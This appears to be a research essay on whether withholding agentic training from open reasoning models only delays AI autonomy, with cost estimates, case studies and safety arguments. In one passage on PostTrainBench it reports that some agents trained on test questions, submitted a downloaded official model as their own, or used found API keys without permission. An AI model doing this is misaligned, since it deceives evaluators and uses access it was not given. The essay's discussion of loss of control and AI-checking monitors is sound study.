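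Open weights are therefore not the main obstacle. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open model is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. If lags of 93 days to six and a half months applied to time horizons, the best open agents could handle tasks of roughly 11 to 22 hours when frontier agents can handle 40-hour tasks. This conversion is rough because neither estimate measures time horizons.

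Even the strongest agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Frontier agents therefore don't prove that more training makes a model competent at everything.

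### The scale of frontier training

Developers of frontier models disclose very little about their agentic RL, so it is hard to compare with DeepSWE's RL run, which used 4,500 tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists RL among the "big bets" behind the model, but that doesn't show how much RL was used. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, says that the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 are undisclosed. Moonshot has disclosed more about Kimi K3. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company published the weights and some of the training infrastructure, including a system called AgentENV, and explained how it collected its data, but kept the datasets private.

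Frontier agents may have had a hundred times as much agentic RL as DeepSWE or a hundred thousand times as much, and outsiders have no good way to tell. The closest public figure is for mid-training, where GLM-5 was trained on text built from about 10 million bug reports and fixes. That is more than 2,000 times as many problems as DeepSWE trained on, but training on text about a fix takes much less compute than attempting one.

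### Agentic training, size or general capability

The gap between a lightly trained agent and a frontier one could come from the amount of agentic training, the model's size, or how capable the model was before that training. These usually increase together. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost 90 times as many as the model behind DeepSWE, and Kimi K3 presumably had far more agentic training too.

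Lightly trained agents are tens of points behind the frontier. Only experiments that change the agentic training and keep the model fixed can separate the effect of that training from other causes of the gap. In Nvidia's experiment, an extra agentic stage raised Super's score by 4 points on the DeepSWE benchmark and left it about the same on SWE-bench Pro. On this evidence, most of the gap is due to something other than agentic training.

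But those experiments may greatly understate what agentic training can do. The added stage was mostly natural text, and the RL run that followed was very short. Frontier developers probably use long RL runs, which these experiments didn't test. Practice at recovering from mistakes should also matter most on long tasks.

GLM-5.2's results suggest that general capability also matters. The Decoder reports that the model nearly ties with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use test, but is well behind on Tool-Decathlon (also called Toolathlon). It is also about ten points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A model that knows less may struggle with unfamiliar applications however much it has practised using tools. But this is only one model, and its agentic training may have covered some kinds of tools better than others.

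### When a narrow agent is enough

Weak transfer matters less to the many users who need an agent for only one kind of work. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training a 7B model on household tasks raised its score on them from 26.6 to 92.0, and its poor results in other settings wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a household agent. Shen and colleagues' agent specialized for Django is a more practical example.

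Such users also choose the scaffold, so they can keep the interface the agent learned. If a website renames "click" to "press", a few lines of code can translate between the two names. The renaming failures are serious for an agent that has to work with whatever tools it finds, but much less so for one that works in a fixed setting.

Repeated attempts close some of the reliability gap. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. The LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* applies this formula to METR's results and estimates that most of the Chinese models it covers needed only two attempts to match the best American model of their time.

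The last Chinese open model on METR's list, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how much depends on the task's length. It dates from November 2025 and is far behind today's open models. A comment on another LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, gives its time horizon as 58 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. These two points imply $\beta \approx 1.03$. The curve then gives the number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success:

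| Length of task for a human | Success per attempt | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 minutes | 50% | 1 |
| 2.3 hours | 29% | 2 |
| 12.6 hours | 7% | 10 |
| 40 hours | 2% | 32 |

Thirty-two attempts might be affordable, but the calculation is much too optimistic. It extends the curve well beyond the tasks the model could usually do, and it assumes that every failure is bad luck. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If that pattern held for any number of attempts, repetition could raise its success rate on such tasks from about half to at most two thirds. Picking out the correct result is also much harder for a research report than for a bug fix with good tests.

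Dividing the work is often more useful than repeating it. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because an agent can do each without the others. An agent that would fail at a whole project on its own may still do a lot of the work if a person can split the project into pieces of an hour or two and check each one.

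## What does the conversion cost outsiders, and how long has it taken?

For a narrow job such as fixing bugs, an outsider can turn an open-weight reasoning model into a fairly good agent for two or three thousand dollars, if there is a better agent to copy. Reinforcement learning without a teacher has cost several times as much, and adding a missing mid-training stage to a large model would cost over $100,000. The first outside agents have often appeared about two months after the model they started from. But the developers of those models weren't trying to stop anyone, so this is weak evidence of how long deliberate withholding would delay outsiders.

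### What an outsider needs

Someone who has only the weights of a reasoning model needs four other things:

- **Demonstrations, or a teacher that can produce them.** Anyone can download several hundred thousand coding trajectories. To get other kinds, an outsider can run an open-weight agent such as GLM-4.5-Air, which fits on eight H100s, or on two at reduced precision.
- **Tasks.** For demonstrations, a codebase may be enough. RL also needs a program that grades every attempt, such as a test suite.
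- **Computing.** RL needs ordinary processors as well as GPUs, because each attempt runs in its own copy of a project. Together AI's cluster could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores.
- **Skill.** Somebody has to keep long training runs working, and notice when a low score comes from a formatting fault instead of bad reasoning.

Engineering skill can partly replace training. Tim Dettmers, who co-wrote the SERA paper, describes raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from about 0% to 24%, apparently without training it. GPT-4o scored about 25% at the time. The smaller model often got function names slightly wrong in its tool calls. Matching each wrong name to the closest real one raised its score to 7%, and closing unfinished tool calls raised it to 14%. Similar fixes produced the rest of the gain.

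### SERA's two runs per example

Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI made their training data by having a teacher model fix bugs that mostly didn't exist.

1. A program picks a random function in a working codebase. It prompts the teacher to fix a bug "downstream" of that function, of a type drawn from a list of 51.
2. The teacher explores the code and usually finds something else to improve, such as a missing check, poor documentation or clumsy structure. This run produces a trajectory and a patch.
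3. The teacher turns the trajectory into a written request for the same change, in the style of a GitHub pull request.
4. In a second run, the teacher gets the original code and the written request, but not the first patch, and tries to make the change again.
5. A program compares the two patches line by line.

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the two patches, the overlap is

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

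If the first patch changes eight lines and the second reproduces six of them, $r$ is 0.75. This "soft verification" replaces the test suites that earlier projects used to check their data. It works on any codebase, including a private one with no tests. A project with 1,000 functions can supply up to 51,000 different prompts.

The line comparison proved mostly unnecessary, so for their large experiments Shen and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which gave them the most data. Their test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066, but with only three training runs per condition, it could easily have missed a real effect.

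They applied the method to 121 Python codebases and trained Qwen3-32B on the resulting data. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 49.5%, averaged over three runs with a 32,000-token context. The teacher, GLM-4.6, scores 60.8% with the same context limit. With the weaker GLM-4.5-Air as teacher, the student reached 46.6%, about four points below that teacher. The two teachers worked equally well until the training sets became large, and the smaller Qwen3-8B reached the same final score, 31.7%, with either one.

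Shen and colleagues put the compute for data and training at 40 GPU-days, or 960 H100-hours, which comes to $1,920 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. The work would take about 30 hours on the 32 GPUs the team started with.

**The $1,920 price is a little low by the paper's figures.** Producing one trajectory with GLM-4.6 and training on it costs about 17 cents, so that amount pays for roughly 11,300 trajectories. The largest measured run with GLM-4.5-Air used 16,000, and the same number from GLM-4.6 would cost about $2,700. The model card describes a training set of 200,000 trajectories, which would cost about $34,000, but that number is probably the size of the whole published collection. A budget of $2,000 to $3,000 seems about right.

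A typical trajectory takes 35 calls to the teacher, and each call includes the whole record so far. As a result, the teacher reprocesses about 749,000 tokens of old context to generate 7,700 new ones. At commercial prices, a trajectory costs 52 cents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 cents with GLM-4.5-Air, including training.

Someone who downloads the published trajectories pays only for training, which costs about 5.6 cents per trajectory. Training a 32B model on 16,000 of them would cost around $900.

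### The 26-fold and 57-fold savings

Shen and colleagues say that their method reaches the same performance as RL at one twenty-sixth of the cost, and the same performance as SWE-smith's synthetic data at one fifty-seventh. Both figures depend on a curve that they fitted to seven training runs:

$$y = c - a\,x^{-b}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $x$ is the cost in thousands of dollars, $c$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast the score approaches it. They compare their method with another agent's by finding the cost at which the curve reaches that agent's score.

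Cao and colleagues used RL to train an agent that scored 39.4% after 4,601 H100-hours, or $9,202 at $2 an hour. Shen and colleagues' curve reaches the same score at $352, about 26 times less. This estimate is fairly solid, because two of the measured runs cost $280 and $560 and scored 38.9% and 39.7%, which would put the saving between 16-fold and 33-fold. Both projects also started from Qwen3-32B. But Shen and colleagues used a teacher, which Cao and colleagues did not, and the $352 doesn't include the cost of training it.

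The 57-fold figure is much weaker. Using SWE-smith's data to reach 32.6% cost $3,395, and the curve reaches that score at $60. Shen and colleagues' cheapest measured run cost $75, so the $60 figure is an extrapolation. The starting models also differ. The SWE-smith score belongs to a student based on Qwen2.5-32B, while the curve describes Qwen3-32B, which already solved 24.4% of the tasks and needed only about eight more points. Using Qwen3-32B for both wouldn't give a reliable ratio either, because the SWE-smith data barely improved that model.

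Extending the curve upwards is just as risky. Shen and colleagues estimate the cost of matching Devstral Small 2, a coding agent from the French company Mistral that scores 50.0% with the same context. Their estimate is $15,000 in one appendix and $47,000 in another, both with GLM-4.5-Air running on rented GPUs.

### What the $2,000 leaves out

The budget covers the final run but not the work of finding a method. Dettmers started working on coding agents in August 2024, and Ethan Shen joined in early 2025 with no experience with them. The project grew to five people, and its computing resources grew to 96 GPUs after the first breakthrough. The team published SERA in January 2026.

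They spent part of that time on two approaches they later dropped. In the first, they trained the model separately to search code and to edit it. With 500 examples, 8B models learned to search nearly as well as the leading models, but editing needed far more data. Training on whole runs worked almost as well as training the two skills separately, so they switched to that simpler method. In the second, they inserted bugs into working code and had a teacher model repair them, much as SWE-smith does. They couldn't afford to run tests on every repair, so they compared lines instead.

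Renting 32 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $560,000, nearly 300 times the price of the final run. The team may have used much less, but developing the recipe still cost far more than the final run. The team has since published the code, data and weights, so the next team can skip most of that development work.

The recipe may still need work on a different model. All of SERA's main experiments used student models from the Qwen3 family, and SWE-smith's disappointing results on Qwen3-32B show that data tuned on one family can fail on another. The finished agent also has some odd behaviors, such as trying to call a submit tool when it runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, which has no such tool.

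### Prices of the harder routes

GPU rental has become more expensive since Shen and colleagues assumed $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an H100 price of $2.95 an hour on November 28. Prices also vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

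At $2.95 per GPU-hour, SERA's 960 GPU-hours would cost about $2,800. DeepSWE, which used RL alone, took about 9,200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $27,000. These estimates don't include the cost of failed experiments or of the CPUs that ran the software projects.

For mid-training, there is a standard estimate of the computing required. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is $6ND$. Moonshot AI mid-trained the 72-billion-parameter Kimi-Dev on about 150 billion tokens, so

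$$C = 6ND = 6 \times (7.2\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{11}) \approx 6.5\times10^{22}$$

In a well-run job, an H100 might do $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, the training would take $1.6\times10^{8}$ seconds on one processor, or 45,000 hours. A cluster of 64 H100s would need about a month. The training would cost $133,000 at $2.95 per processor-hour, or from $123,000 to $159,000 at the October prices.

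Mixture-of-experts models are cheaper to train because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards $N$. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two such models at Nvidia, one using 3 billion parameters per token and the other 12 billion.

The pretraining rows in the next table use the same formula. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, but it hasn't published the cost.

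| Training | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning Kimi-Dev on 8.4 million tokens of demonstrations | 2.5 (estimate) | $7 |
| SERA, data and training | 960 | $2,800 |
| Mid-training Nvidia's Lightning on 100 billion tokens | 1,250 (estimate) | $3,700 |
| RL by Cao and colleagues | 4,601 | $13,600 |
| RL for DeepSWE | 9,180 | $27,000 |
| Mid-training Nvidia's Super on 280 billion tokens | 14,000 (estimate) | $41,000 |
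| Mid-training Kimi-Dev on 150 billion tokens | 45,000 (estimate) | $133,000 |
| Pretraining Qwen3-32B | 4.8 million (estimate) | $14 million |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4 million (estimate) | $16 million |

The estimates are probably too low. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant tokens in a long text, which is considerable at Nvidia's 256,000-token context. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to use processors less fully. The estimates cover only training, and collecting the data can cost more than training on it, as it surely did for OpenSWE's $1.47 million task collection.

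Even if these estimates are off by a factor of two or three, conversion took far less computing than pretraining. SERA used about one five-thousandth of the computing used to pretrain its starting model, and Kimi-Dev's mid-training used a little under 1%. The final step, training Kimi-Dev into an agent on 100 trajectories, needed negligible computing.

$133,000 is a serious but ordinary expense for a small company. Most hobbyists couldn't spend that much, but they could afford to mid-train a model the size of Lightning.

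### What would happen without teachers

The cheapest conversions all learned from the output of models that other developers had already trained as agents. SERA's teachers were GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, SWE-smith's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the LIMI team recorded its 78 trajectories with GPT-5. The $2,000 price depends on another developer having trained a good agent and published its weights or sold access to it.

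If one developer withholds agentic training from its new models while its competitors continue, outsiders still have all the teacher models they need. If every developer withheld it, outsiders would have to rely on older agents, RL or human demonstrations.

Older agents would be the easiest substitute, since nobody can take back published weights or trajectories people have already downloaded. They would probably be good enough to teach a new model to use tools. SERA's weaker teacher did as well as the stronger one on small budgets, so the first part of the training doesn't seem to need an excellent agent. But as new models became better at reasoning, the old agents would fall further behind what those models could do with good training.

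RL isn't limited by a teacher, but a model with no agentic data might first need a few demonstrations, which old trajectories could supply. The cost would rise with the size of the model, since using ten times as many parameters per token takes roughly ten times as much computing for the same number of tokens.

Human demonstrations would be slow and expensive to collect. If a programmer earned $50 an hour and took an hour to record each bug fix, 3,000 recordings would cost $150,000. Shen and colleagues paid $560 to generate 3,000 trajectories and train on them. Programmers also don't usually write down their reasoning before each command. That could matter a great deal, because Qwen3-32B learned nothing useful from demonstrations without reasoning. A language model might be able to add the missing reasoning afterwards, but these projects didn't try it.

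Universal withholding would therefore make the price ten or a hundred times higher for someone who refused to use old agents. For everyone else, the effect would be small at first and grow as the old agents became outdated.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Companies with far more resources than an academic team have also trained agents from other developers' weights. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token.

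Cursor first trained the model further on text that was mostly code, then gave it a short round of SFT. It then ran large-scale RL on tasks like those its users bring, in the same scaffold as the product. The reward also depended on the code's style, the number of steps and how the agent communicated. When a run became too long for the model's context, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The reward for a successful run also applied to its summaries, which reinforced good ones.

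The table shows scores before and after, all measured in Cursor's scaffold, along with the scores Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, by Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, by Cursor | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | – | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |

CursorBench is Cursor's private test, made from its engineers' work. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing benchmarks, and the instructions are much vaguer. On this test, Composer 2 passed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2%, and came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9%. That is an achievement for a company without its own base model, though the test closely matches the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point higher than Moonshot had reported for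 the original model.

Kimi K2.5 was already a capable agent, so Cursor was specialising it, not converting a withheld model. The case is still useful because Cursor didn't train it to copy a teacher during the main stage of training. As an outsider, Cursor used RL to bring the model to the level of the best models of early 2026, at least on one company's kind of work.

Few outsiders could repeat this. The report doesn't give a cost, but the RL run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Each of Cursor's computing clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also had problems that small teams may never meet. For example, faster but less exact division in one low-precision number format made training break down after about a hundred steps.

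Cursor has since moved towards training its own base models. In June, 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor and SpaceX were training Cursor's next model, with over 1.5 trillion parameters, from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs. In November, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) described a report by two US House committees. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, had told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Politics may limit some companies' use of open weights more than the cost of training does.

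### A record of open releases

The next table lists some open-weight models, the first notable agent that outsiders made from each, and the developer's own agentic model.

| Starting model | Outside agent | Time taken | Developer's agentic model | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | Pan and colleagues' agent, December 2024 | 7 weeks | Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 | 8 months |
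| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None well known | – | DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 7 months |
| Mistral Small 3.1, March 2025 | None well known | – | Devstral, May 2025 | 9 weeks |
| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | DeepSWE, July 2025 | 9 weeks | Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 | 12 weeks |
| GLM-4.5, July 2025 | LIMI, September 2025 | 8 weeks | Already an agent | – |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Composer 2, March 2026 | 7 weeks | Already an agent | – |

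Qwen3 is the clearest case, because it began as a strong reasoning model and both outsiders and its developer, Alibaba, later made coding agents from the same generation. Together AI published DeepSWE, an outside agent, on July 2, 2025, about three weeks before Alibaba released the first Qwen3-Coder model. Cao and colleagues' project had already released smaller, much weaker agents in May, within weeks of Qwen3.

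Outsiders took longer to match Alibaba's own work. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solves 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the earliest agent built on Qwen3-32B to pass that score is FrogBoss-32B, with 54.6%. Its makers, who used Claude 4 Sonnet as the teacher, described it in October 2025, about three months after Alibaba's model came out and six months after Qwen3. Alibaba's model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it was a fairly easy target for a 32B model.

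The DeepSeek and Mistral cases are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and outsiders mostly experimented with the much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek itself took seven months to release a model that combined long reasoning with strong tool use. It built that model on an extended version of an earlier base model, not on R1.

Mistral went in the opposite order, releasing its coding agent, Devstral, before its first reasoning model. Long reasoning evidently isn't necessary for building a coding agent. Mistral made Devstral with All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands scaffold. A later version, Devstral Small 2, has 24 billion parameters and scores 68.0% with a 256,000-token context, well above any of the outside agents made from Qwen3-32B.

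**These intervals are shorter than outsiders would need if a developer had tried to withhold agency from its model.** Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot wanted their models to be good at using tools and trained them for it to varying degrees, which gave outsiders a head start they wouldn't get with a withheld model.

Other factors make these intervals too long. Outsiders had little reason to hurry when the developer would probably release its own agent soon, and would have had more reason if the developer had announced that it never would. The early projects also had to invent their methods and build their software, whereas Cursor had already trained two versions of Composer and could reuse its process on a new model. Shen and colleagues published their agent nine months after Qwen3 came out, but someone repeating their final run on the same GPUs would need little more than a day.

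The record is also selective, since it includes the projects that worked and became known. Outsiders can probably produce a first agent within about two months when the starting model is easy to convert, and may need six months to match a developer's model of similar size. There is no case of outsiders converting a strong reasoning model whose developer had deliberately excluded agentic data from its training.

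### AI systems that do the post-training

AI agents can increasingly do this kind of training themselves, so outsiders need less skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and one H100 for ten hours. The agents got no training data or starter code. They had to find or make the data, write the training program and submit a finished model. The full test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

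In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter Google model at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove test problems. Its first attempt used 203,000 examples and timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file error that stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time for another round of training. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in API fees plus the cost of the GPU.

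The best agent in the March 2026 results was Claude Opus 4.6. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official instruction-trained versions. But the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so much of the gain on most tests may have come from learning to answer in the right format.

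Function calling, the test closest to agentic work, is an exception. Worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, but after Opus 4.6 trained them, they averaged 75.9%. In its best run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought the 4-billion-parameter Google model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison isn't fair, because Google trained its version for many purposes and the agent trained for only one, but the agent's approach resembles what an outsider with a single purpose would do.

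The results were erratic. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four base models, despite its best run. The test is also very simple and covers only a small part of an agent's work. The model gets a request and a description of a function, and has to write one correct call.

Newer agents are considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one of the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base. Training by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to Alibaba's official version, which scored 44.8%. The best agent in March had closed 36% of the gap, but that figure is an average over four base models. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% and Alibaba's 84.0%. Other agents, including Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, produced models that scored zero on this test.

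Training one model for function calling would cost around $50. Ten hours on an H100 costs at most $30, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. Rank and colleagues report API fees of $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6, apparently for all 28 combinations, which works out to about $21 to $27 each.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading the official instruction-trained model and submitting it as their own work. Others found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for contaminated data and substituted models, and gave flagged runs the base model's score. An outsider who relied on such an agent would have to check whether the new model was any better.

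Researchers have started to train models for this work directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of post-training tasks and collect trajectories of agents carrying them out, which other models can then learn from, much as coding agents learn from recorded bug fixes. The paper also lists several recent systems that help existing agents with parts of the job, such as finding data or planning experiments.

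None of these tests requires an AI agent to turn a reasoning model into one that can work through long tasks. But Shen and colleagues have published their whole process, and running it mostly involves generating data with an open-weight teacher and starting a standard training job. Agents that can already build a training program from scratch in ten hours could probably do this, if somebody pays the larger GPU bill.

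## Does withholding agentic training suppress autonomy or only delay it?

When a model's weights are public or stolen, withholding agentic training probably only delays autonomy on short tasks. It may suppress some autonomy on long tasks, where training added later hasn't fully made up for a missing earlier stage. A developer that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning can suppress much more autonomy, although users can still run the model in a scaffold.

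How much this matters depends on why developers withhold agentic training. The best-known supporters of withholding it mainly want to prevent AI systems from acquiring goals that nobody chose. If outsiders can cheaply train a model into an agent, withholding protects poorly against misuse, but the outsiders' training doesn't give the developer's own copy any such goals.

### The case for reasoners that don't act

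The fullest case comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency rests on three pillars:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages or running code.
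- **Goal-directedness** is a lasting preference for some outcomes over others.

They claim that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control of AI. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities and explain them. If a chemist asked whether a compound would dissolve kidney stones, it might answer "30%" and give its reasons, and the chemist would decide whether to run the experiment. It could also check an ordinary agent's proposed actions and block any that seem too likely to cause harm.

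Leaving agentic training out of an ordinary reasoning model would not produce a Scientist AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio distinguishes RL that teaches a model to reason, RL that teaches it to act, and RL that rewards it for pleasing human raters. He thinks models can also pick up unintended goals from the raters' approval and from imitating human text in pretraining. Withholding agentic training leaves both sources in place.

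LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, has since worked out the design in more detail. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose giving the model most text as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that supports the approach, gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which would count only as evidence that the company said so. Training would reward the model for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have no direct incentive to learn to influence people.

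Training could still produce a dangerous model by accident, so the LawZero team gives a limit on the probability:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

This bound comes from sorting all possible models into groups with similar training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training starts, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The argument therefore depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The team argues that they are, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training never rewards. That is plausible but theoretical, and the paper doesn't specify a finished system on which to check it.

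The guarantee doesn't cover human misuse or agents built around the model. Bengio and colleagues had already conceded in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened.

Bengio now plans to build an agent on similar lines. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in April, he describes asking the model how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal while staying safe, and acting on the answers. His proposal therefore depends on keeping the goals in an outside program that people can inspect and checking every action for safety, not on agents being hard to build. Anyone with the weights could build the same agent without the check, and Bengio acknowledges that somebody could remove the guardrail.

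Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an earlier version of the idea that general intelligence doesn't require a general agent. It describes advanced AI as a growing range of services that perform tasks. In a talk of the same name (EA Global, 2018), Drexler said that agents "are not central, they are products". Making a model into an agent took a tiny fraction of the computing that went into pretraining it, which fits this view. But it also shows that leaving agency out is a weak safeguard, because if agency is an optional extra, an outsider can add it.

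### The case that tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is the best-known case against tool-only AI. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to people. Gwern objects on economic and technical grounds.

The economic objection is that people slow the work down. Suppose a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

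$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If a person and an AI each take up half the time on a job, making the AI ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. As AI improves, removing the person becomes more valuable, and Gwern expects competition to reward whoever does it. Law or fear of disaster might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but the competitive pressure to remove people would remain.

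The technical objection is that agents also think better. An agent can choose which data to look at, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard part of the problem. Gwern argues that the best agent should always be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can also decline to act and simply be a tool.

Results from Kimi-Dev suggest that the advantage of working as an agent can be small on short tasks, since the model fixed about as many bugs when following a program's preset steps as it did as an agent. But only the agent found the cause of the SymPy bug. Agency seems to matter most when a system has to work out the problem as it goes, which is also when a person would find it most tedious to carry out each step.

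*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave like an agent, whether or not its developer wants that. If so, a strong enough reasoner might become an agent without any agentic training. Yandex's checkpoint trained on reasoning without tool use remained a weak agent even after fine-tuning, which is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. But that was one mid-sized model, and much better reasoners might need less agentic training.

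A tool could also recommend turning it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when a system looks for the best plan, that plan might involve using the system itself, since it is one of its owner's most capable resources. A person would still have to agree, but the suggestion might be good by the owner's standards.

The main practical objection to Scientist AI in 2026 was that it may arrive too late to matter. 80000_Hours summarises the critics' reasons: frontier AI is advancing very fast and is very expensive to match. LawZero's funding has grown and includes CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But a frontier-scale model would cost billions. Leaving agentic training out of an existing reasoning model would be much quicker, which is an argument for withholding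 it even though doing so provides less safety.

### The four premises of the delay argument

The argument that withholding only delays autonomy needs four premises:

1. Outsiders can get the weights.
2. Converting the model is cheap.
3. The converted model is as capable as one that its developer trained as an agent.
4. Somebody will do it.

The public always has **access to the weights** of a downloadable model but usually not to those of a hosted one. However, an open model of similar ability to the hosted one tends to appear within three to seven months. If the open model was trained as an agent, withholding agentic training from the hosted model kept that level of autonomy from the public for only those few months.

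The premise of **cheap conversion** is well supported for narrow work such as fixing bugs, where a few thousand dollars can be enough if there is a better agent to copy. The best objection is that nobody has publicly converted a strong reasoner whose developer deliberately excluded agentic data. Such a model might need a whole extra stage of training, costing perhaps $100,000 or more, which would deter hobbyists but not companies, well-funded criminal groups, or governments. I expect the premise to hold, though conversion will probably cost more than the headline figures suggest.

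Equal capability is the weakest premise. Without its agentic stage, Nvidia's Super nearly caught up with the full version on short bug fixes, but it solved about a quarter fewer of the long tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. The gap might be larger against a developer that uses very long RL, which outsiders would struggle to copy.

However, an outsider rarely needs to match the developer. Misuse requires only an agent that can do a particular job, and a model that falls a quarter short of its potential may still be good enough. It may also be better than last year's fully trained agents if its reasoning is much stronger. So this premise is probably false as stated, but a weaker one would often support the argument.

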